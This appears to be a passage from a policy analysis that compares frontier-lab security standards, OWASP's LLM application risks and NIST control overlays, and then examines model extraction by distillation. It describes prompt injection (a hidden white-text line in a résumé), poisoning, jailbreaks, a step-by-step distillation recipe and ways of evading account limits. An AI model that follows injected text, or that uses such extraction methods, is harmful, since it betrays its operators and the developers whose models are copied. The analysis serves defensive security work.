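The best explanation for the lack of citations is that the two sides have different jobs. Similarly, a bank's vault designers and the people who write its card fraud rules both protect the bank's money, but nobody would expect the vault's plans to cite the fraud rules. One group needs to know about drills and explosives and the other about stolen card numbers, so a combined manual would give each a lot of material it couldn't use.

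The same applies to AI. A bank that rents a model can't vet the developer's staff or shield its data centre. A developer that follows the SL5 Standard has no customers on the protected network. Thiergart and colleagues mark part of one control as "not applicable" because it deals with publicly accessible components. Much of OWASP's advice is about what strangers can do to an application through its inputs, so it is less useful for a network that strangers can't reach.

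Short documents are also easier to follow. CoSAI thinks OWASP's list succeeds because it "prioritizes actionable guidance over comprehensive coverage". Thiergart and colleagues left things out for a similar reason. They describe only what SL5 adds to existing high-security requirements so that a security team can see what is new, which would have been harder if they had also listed every other risk to an AI system.

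Chang and colleagues compare their framework with four others on seven criteria and give their own a "yes" on all seven. But its coverage is so broad that a security team adopting it would have to decide which of the 112 subtechniques mattered, and the seven criteria don't include the strength of the attacker. A bank would probably get more from a list of ten risks in order of priority, and a developer would probably get more from a document about one kind of attacker.

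On the division-of-labour view, authors should stay specialised and leave connecting the frameworks to people who do that well. A large organisation employs security staff to choose frameworks and fit them together, and other people can write guides to help them. RAND's tool is one such guide. In September 2026 OWASP publicised another, a "crosswalk" that connects its own guidance with established security, risk and compliance frameworks.

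If this explanation is right, the two sides should ignore each other where their subjects differ and cite each other where their subjects meet. The evidence fits the first prediction well. It would be strange for the SL5 Standard to discuss whether a chat assistant quotes the right overdraft fee, or for OWASP to tell a bank how far apart to put its security doors.

### Where their subjects meet

The second half fits less well. Thiergart and colleagues discuss at some length attacks that are also on OWASP's list. They warn that training data may contain backdoors, prompts may contain jailbreaks, and code may contain text designed to fool a model reviewing it. The last is prompt injection, though they don't use the term.

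Their defence first sends all outside data to a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated detectors screen it and quarantine anything suspicious, and people then review all or a sample of the quarantined data. The developer keeps examples of the attacks it finds and records which version of the detector screened each piece of data, so that it can recheck the data when detection improves. The standard treats this kind of harmful input as malicious code, like a virus.

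This is an obvious place to cite AI 100-2 or OWASP, but Thiergart and colleagues cite two academic surveys from 2018. Those surveys predate the chat assistants and agents that OWASP writes about.

The missing citation may do little harm, because a developer can follow the requirements without having read OWASP. Both groups also limit what a fooled model can do, though nothing in their references suggests that either learned from the other.

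The missing citation on OWASP's side could do more harm, because a bank that hosts its own model might never learn that RAND's levels exist. OWASP's specialisation is a good reason to leave out the details of weight security, but it should still include one sentence telling organisations that host their own models where to find them. That would be enough to fix the problem without restoring the Model Theft entry.

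The two sides rarely cite each other mainly because they divide the labour. That division seems to have arisen more because each side wrote for its own readers than because they planned it.

### Who writes and who pays

The two sides may rarely cite each other because their authors don't know each other. If so, the two sides should have different authors, employers and funders, and ideally there would be some sign that the authors were unaware of the other side's work.

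People on both sides work for some of the same companies. In the SL5 Standard, Thiergart and colleagues thank 19 people, including OpenAI's chief information security officer, four people from Anthropic (one of them its deputy security chief), and former security chiefs of Google DeepMind and Google Cloud. Executives in such jobs are normally responsible for the security of their company's products as well as its internal systems, so they had very probably heard of OWASP. On the other side, one of the two editors of CoSAI's paper works at Anthropic and co-chairs the project's technical steering committee. Anthropic had listed RAND's report as security guidance in its policy two months before CoSAI approved the paper, so someone at the company knew about the report.

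None of the people CoSAI credits appear in the SL5 Standard's author list or acknowledgements. This is weak evidence of a divide between the two sides, because large organizations have many security staff and different people write different papers. Two Cisco employees worked on the CoSAI paper, one of them as a leader of the group that wrote it, but neither is an author of Cisco's own framework, which is also on the application side. Similarly, nobody who wrote RAND's 2024 report on weights is listed as an author of its 2026 tool.

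The acknowledgements don't settle the matter either. Thiergart and colleagues say the list is unfinished and the people on it don't necessarily endorse the whole document. A security chief may have advised on buildings or staff vetting and never seen the references. Drafts and meeting notes would be better evidence. They would favour the division-of-labour explanation if they showed that somebody had suggested citing OWASP and the group had decided against it, whereas separate circles would look more likely if nobody had ever raised it.

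A weaker version of the explanation is more convincing. People can know about a document without considering it relevant to their work. The SL5 Standard's many government references suggest that it draws mainly on the work of people who guard state secrets, while CoSAI draws mainly on frameworks that companies already use. The same employer can have staff in both traditions.

Money might reinforce these habits. When OWASP announced the 2026 list, it welcomed four new sponsors, F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo, and quoted several security companies praising the project. A security company can sell a bank a product that monitors the bank's AI agents, but it can't sell the bank protection from a spy at its model supplier. Sponsors therefore have more to gain from a list of application risks than from advice about protecting weights.

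That doesn't show that sponsors influenced the choice of entries. Cisco is some evidence against such influence, because it also sells security products, yet its framework includes model theft. On the lab side, the SL5 Standard doesn't name the Task Force's funders, so one can't tell whether different funding helps explain why the two sides rarely cite each other.

### A security level is hard to map

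The difference in kind between the documents explains why OWASP's appendix has no entry for RAND's levels. Mapping one document to another requires items that correspond. OWASP can connect prompt injection to a technique in ATLAS because both describe something an attacker does, and it can connect a risk to a control because the control is something a defender does about that risk. But SL3 is a whole collection of measures, and no single risk on OWASP's list corresponds to it.

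If this is a real obstacle, mappings should appear once somebody breaks weight security into smaller pieces. RAND's tool supports that, because Hodgson and colleagues worked with individual controls, such as encrypting a file or locking a room, and could connect each one to OWASP's threats. The SL5 Standard also consists of individual controls, so somebody could now map it the same way. For example, its control that treats poisoned training data as malicious code clearly matches OWASP's entry on data and model poisoning.

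Another mapping might not be welcome. CoSAI complains that existing frameworks already overlap, and that security teams waste time reconciling their terms instead of building defences. It wants frameworks to converge rather than multiply. An author who agrees might hesitate to add another mapping, especially after seeing what happened to RAND's.

Differences in kind explain the missing mappings, but not why the two sides don't mention each other at all. CoSAI's paper discusses several kinds of frameworks in prose, including a government maturity model and an academic repository, without needing their units to match. It could have given RAND's levels a paragraph in the same way.

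### Dates and secrecy

Publication dates explain a few of the omissions. OWASP's 2023 list came out before RAND's report, and the SL5 Standard came out five months before OWASP's 2026 list. But RAND's report was available to CoSAI in 2025, to Cisco at the end of that year and to OWASP in 2026. Thiergart and colleagues could have cited OWASP's 2025 edition. If timing were the main cause, the two sides should also have cited each other more often as each published more. The six documents show no such trend, and the oldest is one of the two that cite the other side substantively.

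Frequent revision may matter more than the original dates. The label LLM10 has referred to a different risk in each of three editions. Buildings and chips take years to produce, so anyone writing requirements for them has a good reason not to cite a numbered list that may change in the meantime. RAND could have avoided part of this problem by citing the edition as well as the number, as it did for OWASP's list of API risks, where every label includes the year 2023.

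Secrecy may be one reason why application-side authors write so little about how developers protect their weights, since they can hardly recommend defences they know nothing about. It would be a good explanation if the missing material were confidential, and Chang and colleagues do complain that much of the method behind developers' security guidelines is proprietary or public only in outline, so outsiders can't reproduce or check it.

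But secrecy doesn't explain why the application side ignores documents on protecting weights that anyone can read. RAND published its levels, attack methods and recommended measures, and the SL5 Task Force published its draft and asked for comments. Secrecy is an even weaker explanation for why the weight side rarely cites OWASP, which publishes its lists for free.

Restricted access could become a better explanation for the lack of citations in future. Ee and colleagues advised the owners of databases about AI-enabled attacks to consider limiting public access, because the information might help attackers. The advice is sensible for some material, but authors without access wouldn't be able to cite such a database or check their own lists against it.

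## The case for one shared catalogue of controls

RAND's tool mapped its controls to a numbered entry on OWASP's list, and the mapping broke when OWASP rearranged the list. If the developer and the bank wrote their requirements in terms of one catalogue from the start, nobody would have to maintain such a mapping. SP 800-53 is the obvious candidate. Both would use its names for safeguards, and each would decide how strictly to apply a given safeguard.

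Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025) argued for one shared catalogue of controls in a presentation for NIST, *New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Project*. They expect the controls for AI systems to be largely similar to those for other software. Many organisations already use SP 800-53, and NIST publishes a companion guide for assessing whether a control is in place. Pillitteri and Vassilev also noted that AI security guidelines are often very high-level, and that organisations need ones they can assess consistently. For example, two auditors could easily disagree about whether a bank had followed even a good guideline such as "limit what the model can access".

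### What a control looks like

SP 800-53 sorts its controls into families with two-letter codes, such as SC for System and Communications Protection and SI for System and Information Integrity. A number in brackets marks an enhancement, which adds to the basic control. For example, SC-28 requires an organisation to protect stored information, and SC-28(3) adds that it must provide protected storage for its cryptographic keys.

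The text of SC-28(3) then lets the organisation choose a hardware-protected key store or write in its own safeguards. A blank or choice of this kind is called a parameter. A short discussion after the text explains the control but doesn't add requirements.

SC-28(3) requires protected storage for cryptographic keys and lets an organization either specify its own safeguards or choose a hardware-protected key store. A bank might specify "encrypted files on a server that four administrators can reach". Thiergart and colleagues choose the hardware option for the SL5 Standard, and add that the keys must sit in a dedicated part of the accelerator that the host computer can't reach. The bank and an AI developer following the SL5 Standard would both be implementing SC-28(3), but their keys would have very different levels of protection.

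An overlay makes such choices for a whole class of systems. It usually starts from a baseline, a ready-made selection of controls, and can add, change or remove controls. NIST publishes baselines for systems where a breach would do low, moderate or high harm. According to Pillitteri and Vassilev, any stakeholder or community of interest can write an overlay, so a non-profit task force is as free to do so as NIST.

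### Why the SL5 Standard is an overlay

Thiergart and colleagues give three reasons for writing their standard this way:

- SP 800-53 is "battle-tested" and the usual choice for high-security organisations.
- Organisations that already implement its controls will find the new standard easier to adopt.
- An overlay shows the "diff", a programmer's word for the changes between two versions, so readers can see what SL5 adds.

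The last reason is the most convincing because the draft has several good examples. Under the usual rules for secure government rooms, only unencrypted traffic has to travel through hardened or alarmed conduit. The SL5 Standard requires this for all Weight Enclave traffic that leaves a Red Zone, even if it is encrypted. FedRAMP requires government-validated encryption, while the SL5 Standard sets a minimum validation level for the devices that encrypt traffic between sites. A security team that knows the existing rules can immediately see what it would have to change.

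"Battle-tested" is a weaker reason. Wide use shows that organisations can implement the controls, but not that the controls stop the most capable states.

The catalogue also doesn't cover everything the Task Force needs. SP 800-53 has a family of physical controls, which the standard uses for things like interlocking doors, but Thiergart and colleagues found no direct equivalent for their requirements on constructing facilities, such as continuous walls, soundproofing and shielding. They put these requirements in a separate section based on the US intelligence community's rules.

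### NIST's own overlays

NIST started its project with a concept paper, released on 14 August 2025, that proposed five use cases (NIST, 2025). NIST later assigned these use cases to four planned reports, with a fifth to explain the method (NIST, 2026).

| Use case | Example | Planned report | Published by 20 October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adapting and using generative AI | An assistant that summarises documents for the bank's staff | 8605B | Description in the concept paper |
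| Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | A model that screens the bank's job applicants | 8605A | The same, and an annotated outline |
| Using a single AI agent | An assistant that freezes lost cards | 8605D | Description in the concept paper |
| Using several AI agents together | One agent that investigates a fraud report and another that blocks the payment | 8605D | Description in the concept paper |
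| Security controls for AI developers | The company that trains the bank's model | 8605C | Description in the concept paper |

Having all five overlays in one series puts the third position into practice. The bank and its supplier would each have their own overlay on the same catalogue. The series would also help a bank that hosts its own model, because the generative use case includes models on an organisation's premises and NIST lists model weights among the components the overlays will address.

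The developers' overlay will draw on two other NIST publications, according to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*. SP 800-218A adapts NIST's advice on writing secure software to generative AI and to dual-use foundation models, which are general-purpose models that people could also use to cause serious harm. It identifies the security-critical parts of a model and good practices for protecting them. Draft AI 800-1 covers managing the risk that people will misuse such models.

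NIST wants to map the controls in SP 800-53 to both SP 800-218A and AI 800-1, if it has the resources. If SP 800-218A included a recommendation to protect a certain file, for example, the mapping could point to SC-28 for protecting it in storage and AC-6 for limiting who can access it. AI 800-1 may be harder to map because it deals with what people do with a model's abilities, whereas SP 800-53 mostly deals with protecting systems and information. For example, a customer may ask a model for help with a weapon without breaking into any system.

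The project is behind schedule. NIST once aimed to issue its first public draft early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In January 2026 it planned to release drafts of the method and the predictive overlay by the fiscal year's third quarter, which ended in June. On 20 October the project page still had only the concept paper and the outline. NIST intends to finish the whole series in 2027 if it has the resources.

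NIST renamed the project from COSAiS to COSIS on 20 October 2026. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* explains that an executive order of 29 September requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". NIST left its earlier documents unaltered. The five use cases are also unchanged, and the project still covers software that sorts résumés. The new abbreviation could cause confusion because SI already stands for System and Information Integrity in SP 800-53, where SI-3, for example, is a control on malicious code.

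### What the January outline contains

NIST built the outline by mapping the attacks in AI 100-2 to controls in SP 800-53 and identifying the controls that an organisation should already have. It then tailored controls to the use case, including some of these. Each worked control ends with the codes of the attacks it addresses, so readers can see why NIST chose it. RAND's levels and OWASP's list aren't linked to each other in this way.

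The outline gives 11 controls as worked examples and proposes 48 more. In all 11, NIST adds to the discussion but leaves the requirement unchanged. It fills in a parameter in only one, RA-5, which covers vulnerability scanning. There it recommends scanning when the system is deployed, after significant changes, and "at organization-defined intervals based on risk assessment", so the organisation still has to choose the intervals. NIST says the examples are only illustrative, so the finished overlay may be stricter, but so far NIST leaves most decisions about strictness to the organisation.

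NIST also assumes that the organisation has a working security programme and has implemented the baseline for moderate harm. That is reasonable for a federal agency or a large bank. A start-up with six employees would have to do much other work before the overlay made sense, and would probably get more from OWASP's list.

In the outline's notes on SC-7(10), which is about preventing exfiltration, NIST suggests that a leak may do less harm during development and training, when ordinary IT methods may be able to prevent it. A bank training a small model to rank job applicants can probably accept that assumption, but it would be wrong for a frontier developer. Thiergart and colleagues put training in the most protected zone of their network, because the weights are there and a state may want them. So the developers' overlay can't simply copy the one for predictive AI, even where both select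 the same control.

### Malicious code, from viruses to résumés

SI-3 is the best control for testing how much a shared catalogue can do, because the SL5 Standard applies it to attacks that are also on OWASP's list. It has four parts:

1. Run protection against malicious code where data enters and leaves the system, using signatures of known threats, other methods, or both.
2. Update that protection automatically.
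3. Scan the system at set intervals and outside files as they arrive, then block, quarantine or otherwise deal with anything malicious and alert somebody.
4. Deal with false alarms and their effect on the system's availability.

The organisation fills in how often and where to scan, what to do about malicious code and whom to alert. In its discussion of the control, NIST gives viruses, worms, Trojan horses and spyware as examples of malicious code.

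Thiergart and colleagues add only two sentences of guidance to SI-3. They treat poisoned training data, jailbreak attempts and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model make a mistake) as malicious code, and apply the standard protections to them. They don't fill in any of the control's blanks.

The strict requirements are in a different family, Access Control. Thiergart and colleagues put the staging area for outside data in AC-4, the control on information flow, and the human review in AC-4(9). In AC-4(15), they require the screening to cover anything a model might read, including configuration files, images, audio and video. Someone who compared two organisations on SI-3 alone would miss nearly all of these requirements.

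NIST's outline has less on the subject and only lists SI-3 itself among 48 further controls. Pillitteri and Vassilev had included SI-3 in a "notional example" of 11 controls against model poisoning, so they and the Task Force agree that it has some role there. The most closely related control that the outline discusses in detail is SI-3(8), on detecting unauthorised commands. NIST advises organisations to parse incoming data for system-level commands, much as they would look for SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a form. It advises detecting even commands that couldn't run, because the attacker may learn something from the system's response.

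OWASP's advice on prompt injection assumes that some attacks will get through, so it mostly concerns what a fooled model can do.

Suppose the bank uses a language model to screen job applications, and an applicant adds a line in white text telling the model to recommend her. Software that looks for system-level commands would catch an instruction to delete a database table, but it could easily let through a polite English sentence. Under the SL5 Standard, her application would wait in the staging area until a detector had screened it, and a person might look at it if the detector flagged it. A team following OWASP would also try to filter the application, but would expect the line to reach the model sooner or later, so it would make sure the model couldn't invite or reject anyone by itself.

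| | SL5 Standard | NIST's January outline | OWASP on prompt injection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kind of AI | Frontier models on an isolated network | Predictive models | Applications built on language models |
| What to look for | Poisoned data, jailbreak attempts, adversarial examples | System-level commands in the input | Text that makes the model act against its operator's intentions |
| Main defence | Hold data back until it passes screening | Detect and disable malicious code | Limit what a fooled model can do |
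| Human check | Reviewers examine all or some of the quarantined data | None specified in SI-3(8) | The user approves privileged actions |
| Trust in detection | Insufficient against sophisticated attackers | Not discussed | Insufficient against persistent attackers |
| Parameters filled in | None in SI-3, several in AC-4 | None in SI-3(8) | Has no parameters |

The SL5 Standard and OWASP agree on more than their main defences suggest. Thiergart and colleagues don't rely on detection alone either, and tell organisations to invest in improving it. In its general discussion of SI-3, NIST similarly acknowledges that organisations that can't detect ordinary malicious code rely on other controls, such as monitoring that keeps software from doing anything beyond its intended job. This is very close to OWASP's advice on excessive agency, although NIST wrote it before the first OWASP list for language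 models.

OWASP's advice therefore fits into the catalogue, though mostly outside SI-3. Its closest match is AC-6, which covers least privilege. In the outline, NIST extends AC-6 to AI agents and suggests giving each automated service its own identity, with access only to specified data. AC-3, which covers enforcing access rules, looks like the right place for OWASP's policy engine.

NIST's outline and OWASP disagree about SQL injection, at least if the outline is applied to language models. OWASP points out that the usual defence against SQL injection doesn't carry over to these models, because they can't cleanly separate commands from data. But NIST wrote the outline for predictive models, many of which don't follow written instructions at all, so its advice may be fine there. The overlay on generative AI will be a better test of whether the two disagree.

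The bank also has less time to act than the developer. A developer can leave a training dataset in quarantine for a week, but a customer who has lost a card needs an answer in seconds. If the bank's assistant received 100,000 messages a day and a filter wrongly flagged 1% of them, reviewers would have 1,000 harmless messages to check. At two minutes each, that is about 33 hours of work a day, all while customers wait. So the bank can use the same control as the developer, but it has to fill in the blanks differently.

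### Security levels for federal suppliers

Controls still need some rule for how strict to be. Mitch and colleagues sketch one in their hypothetical scheme for authorising AI developers to sell to the federal government. It would extend FedRAMP, and its tiers use RAND's security levels:

| Tier | Harm if someone modified or compromised the model during development | Example of data | Security required |
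| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Moderate | Personnel and financial records | Equivalent of SL1 to SL3 |
| Moderate | Serious | Law enforcement data, security data on critical infrastructure | Equivalent of SL4 |
| High | Severe or catastrophic | Secret and Top Secret material | Equivalent of SL5 |

The developer would write a security plan and hire an accredited outside assessor. If the developer passed the assessment, the authorisation would last for a set period, such as two years, with monitoring throughout. Mitch and colleagues suggest using NIST's standards for AI security once they exist, and consider RAND's levels a useful starting point until then. The industry-run scheme they sketch would take requirements from both SP 800-53 and RAND's 2024 report, so they evidently think the two can work together.

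The names of the tiers could cause confusion. NIST's outline also assumes a "moderate" system, but it uses the word for a level of harm from a breach, as defined in a federal standard, and so applies the moderate baseline of SP 800-53. In Mitch and colleagues' RAND table, "moderate" corresponds to SL4, which is meant to stop most state operations. A supplier could truthfully say that it had implemented the moderate baseline, and an official who had read only the RAND table might think the supplier could withstand an attack by an intelligence agency.

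The low tier is also wide, ranging from stopping amateurs to stopping crime syndicates, so the scheme would have to specify which level a supplier of personnel software needed to reach.

A more serious problem is that the tier depends on how the government uses the model. An agency might use one of the world's most capable models to sort job applications, which would put the model in the low tier. A spy who stole the weights would get the same model that another agency might use to analyse intelligence. Requiring every model to meet the highest tier at which any agency used it would fix that case, but a very capable model that no agency used for secrets could still stay in the low tier. To protect weights, the tier would also have to depend on what the model can do.

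### What the 2026 defence act requires

Congress has already ordered something similar for the US Department of Defense. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, has two sections on AI security that divide the subject roughly as the lab-level and application-security documents do.

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to develop and implement a security policy for the department's AI. The policy must address prompt injection, jailbreaks, data leakage, model extraction, tampering and supply chain attacks, among other threats. It must also cover the adoption of "industry-recognized frameworks", which could easily include OWASP's lists, though Congress doesn't name any frameworks. The section also requires the secretary to review the department's existing practices and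 report on them by 31 August 2026.

The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) is closer to the frameworks for AI labs. It requires a framework for the physical security and cybersecurity of the AI that the department acquires, explicitly including model weights, training data and the methods behind a model. The framework must cover insider threats and theft. Its requirements must be proportionate to the national security risk if someone stole the technology or tampered with it, so they can depend on a model's capability as well as the sensitivity of the data.

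Section 1513 also comes close to calling for a shared catalogue. Where feasible, the framework must draw on documents such as NIST's SP 800 series, which includes SP 800-53, and extend the department's existing schemes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification. Mondaq's *CMMC for AI* describes this certification as a unified assessment model for contractors that handle certain regulated data. Any extra requirements for the most capable AI should be designed for all the department's software where feasible, with AI-specific components if necessary.

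The government's strictest requirements must give protection similar to that of national security systems, such as those used for intelligence work. That is probably less than SL5, because it would be roughly the SL5 Standard's starting point. Thiergart and colleagues plan to build the complete SL5 overlay on the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which already incorporates the control rules for national security systems.

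Congress required a progress report on the Section 1513 framework after 180 days but set no deadline for finishing it. It also told the secretary to weigh the benefits of each requirement against any slowdown in AI development. The rules will bind only companies with defence contracts. Still, a company that trains a model for the department and one that hosts it could both get requirements from the same catalogue, adjusted to their different tasks.

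### Would the controls stop anyone?

The main objection to a shared catalogue is that a list of completed controls doesn't show that any particular attacker would fail. The bank and the developer can both implement SC-28(3), but a thief who defeated the bank's four administrators might still fail against the developer's hardware. NIST's baselines don't show which attackers would fail either, because they depend on how much harm a breach of the system would do, which doesn't determine how capable its attackers are.

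A shared vocabulary could even make matters worse. If the bank's supplier sends it a spreadsheet with a tick beside every control, the bank may think it has learned more than it has. Mitch and colleagues warn of a "checklist mentality" in government-led schemes, where companies do the minimum instead of trying to improve their security. NIST tells organisations that its overlays are optional and that they can borrow as many or as few suggestions as they like, so a supplier could say it follows COSIS after adopting very few of them.

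Voluntary documents can also become minimum standards without a formal decision. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* predicts that another voluntary NIST document, the Cyber AI Profile, could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs. If the same happened to the overlays, companies would have a strong reason to implement the listed controls and nothing more.

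The best reply is that RAND's levels have the same weakness. Each level refers to a type of attacker, but a company implements RAND's list of measures. RAND relied on expert judgement to link the two, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. A developer that had done everything on the SL4 list would also lack proof that it could stop the type of attacker SL4 is meant to stop, so abandoning SP 800-53 wouldn't solve the problem.

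An overlay can also specify which attacker it is meant to withstand. The SL5 Standard opens by describing the operation it is meant to withstand, and Thiergart and colleagues choose parameters with that operation in mind, as in their rule about using two makers of encryption devices. Another organisation can disagree with that choice, but it can see the choice and the reason for it. NIST could do the same in the developers' overlay by stating which of RAND's attacker classes each set of parameters is for.

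Mitch and colleagues suggest a further remedy in their scheme for government-enforced standards. Every covered developer would implement a prescribed set of controls, roughly in line with SL3. Developers of the riskiest models would also have to achieve a required result, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from stealing or tampering with the weights, but could choose how. Inspectors could check for specific controls, and the government would test whether the controls worked in combination by trying to break in.

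This answers most of the objection for ordinary attackers. A bank can hire a team about as good as the criminals it fears, and learn a lot from whether the team gets in. The answer is weaker at SL5, because no test will copy 1,000 people working for years with a state's secret tools. A test can still expose a developer's failures, but passing it only means the developer has survived a smaller attack than the one it is preparing for.

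The shared catalogue is worth having mainly because it makes security claims specific enough to argue about. To use it well, a bank would ask its supplier for a list of control numbers, and also ask how the supplier had filled in the blanks in those controls, which attackers it had in mind, and who had tried to break in since.

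## Models copied by querying, hosted by others or tampered with

A bank and its supplier could fill in every blank of a shared catalogue well and still fail to protect the model. The supplier's controls protect a weights file and the bank's protect an application, but a rival can copy the model's abilities by querying it, other companies may hold copies of the file, and someone may have altered the model before the bank first used it.

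### How to copy a model by asking it questions

Model extraction usually works by distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of a stronger one (the teacher). Developers openly do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. A rival can do the same with a model it only rents:

1. Write a large number of prompts about one skill, such as fixing bugs in software.
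2. Send them to the teacher and save the answers, with the teacher's reasoning if possible.
3. Throw out the bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
4. Train the student to produce the answers that are left.

The teacher model can also provide the scores a student model needs for reinforcement learning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric.

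The student model has its own weights, which needn't resemble the teacher's. Encrypting the teacher's weights or keeping them in an enclave doesn't prevent this copying, because the copier needs only the answers the teacher gives paying customers.

Researchers have recovered weights through an API, but only a small part of a model. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) attacked the final layer. Suppose a model reduces its input to 2,000 internal numbers, then multiplies them by a fixed table to get a score for each of 100,000 possible next tokens. Each list of 100,000 scores then lies in the same 2,000-dimensional space. Someone who collects slightly more than 2,000 lists can work out the size of that space and, up to a linear transformation, the table itself. Carlini and colleagues did this to two of OpenAI's older models for less than $20.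 The attack doesn't recover the deeper layers, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response.

Distillation copies much more of what a buyer cares about. In its paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek used its own model, R1, to teach a smaller one. The smaller model trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked reasoning, and then solved 72.6% of the problems in a mathematics competition. The same small model reached 47.0% when DeepSeek instead trained it directly by large-scale reinforcement learning.

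The gains from distillation vary by skill, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls them "very jagged". A lab without its own training pipeline for a skill can improve enormously by copying the leader, but most distillation is fairly benign processing of existing data. OWASP said in 2023 that nobody could copy a language model completely by querying it, partly because some of its answers are nonsense, but that a copier could get around some of the limits by having the model write training data for another model.

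A copier also has to keep sending queries, while a thief with the weights file gets everything the model can do at once. When Anthropic released a new model during a campaign by MiniMax, another Chinese company, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But the copier shares one advantage with the thief, because the copied model is unlikely to inherit the original's safeguards.

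### What developers reported

Anthropic has provided the most detailed counts. It published the first three in February 2026 and gave the fourth in a letter to two US senators in June, as Euronext reported.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax together |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Included in the 24,000 |
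| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Included in the 24,000 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million, from 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Almost 25,000 |

The first three all wanted Claude's skill at reasoning, coding or using tools. DeepSeek also asked for inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted these answers to train its own models to avoid censored topics.

OpenAI made similar complaints. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes a letter of 12 February 2026 in which OpenAI told a congressional committee that Chinese companies were using "third-party routers" to get around its restrictions. OpenAI added that the companies had moved from collecting reasoning to multi-stage pipelines that also generate and clean data.

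The US government has since backed the American companies' accusations. The NSA, CISA and FBI name the four companies in the table, plus StepFun and Z.AI, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say the six have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They date Moonshot's campaign to mid-2025 at the latest, and Alibaba's and MiniMax's copying to late 2025.

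The accusations warrant some caution, partly because the exchange counts come from a company that competes with the accused and campaigns for export controls that would hamper them. The Chinese embassy in Washington denied the accusations, according to TechRadar. The agencies' advisory also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1. The agencies may mean later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they don't say so.

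It seems hard to doubt that copying happened on a large scale, but it's less clear how much it contributed. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy, but DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are less than a fifth of the number of examples it used to train its own small models. DeepSeek may have taken far more from other developers. Outsiders don't have the copied data, so they can't tell how good R1 would have been without it.

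### Why a limit on each account fails

RAND includes a query limit at SL3, and OWASP recommends rate limits and quotas, according to SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models*. Both sets of frameworks therefore already share this control, but it does little against an organised effort to copy a model.

Suppose someone copying a model needs 10 million answers and has 20,000 accounts. They need to ask only 500 questions from each account, so a limit of 1,000 per account would not stop them. Lowering the limit to 250 would annoy many honest customers, and the copier could get around it by opening another 20,000 accounts.

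The real figures are similar. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account over 45 days, or roughly 26 a day, which a programmer could easily exceed in a morning.

New accounts are also fairly easy to get. Anthropic described resellers who run networks of fraudulent accounts and replace each one when Anthropic bans it. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copiers' requests with those of unrelated customers. Lawfare reports that intermediaries create fake identity documents and, when those fail, travel to low-income countries to recruit people who can pass an identity check in person. Professors, students and hobbyists who can't otherwise get American models also buy access this way, so the market would survive even if the AI companies stopped buying. Identity checks make each account more expensive, but probably not expensive enough to deter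 a large company.

A developer can spot copying more easily by comparing accounts. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent requests in coordinated patterns. A prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst becomes suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs from the agencies' advisory, such as accounts that run day and night or hit their maximum usage as soon as they open.

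The bank might also show some of these signs. Its assistant answers customers all night and might reach full volume on its first day. The agencies advise developers to give suspected copiers subtly altered answers, and say developers can move them to less capable models without notice. If a developer wrongly suspected the bank, the bank's customers would get worse answers and nobody at the bank would know why. A bank with a direct contract and a verified identity is unlikely to have this problem, but one that buys access through a reseller could look a lot like a copier.

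### Hiding the reasoning

By October 2026 Anthropic had changed its approach. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) said early evidence suggested that new methods had left copiers harvesting around 90 to 99% less data.

The new defences mainly protect the reasoning that Claude writes out before it answers, which copiers value more than the answers. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* describes limits on moving reasoning between accounts, a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and penalties for people who persist, including bans, lower usage limits and charges for blocked requests. According to CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial*, one lab ran a test of 12,000 requests, each with a different trick for extracting the reasoning.

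The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic puts the classifier's false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate were the same across applications, the classifier could still block up to 100 legitimate requests a day in an application that receives 100,000.

A 90% cut may still leave a copier with enough data, depending on how much they wanted. Someone who would have collected 10 million pieces of reasoning still gets a million, which is more than DeepSeek needed for its small models. A 99% cut would leave 100,000. The 90% figure is Anthropic's own and covers only its own platform.

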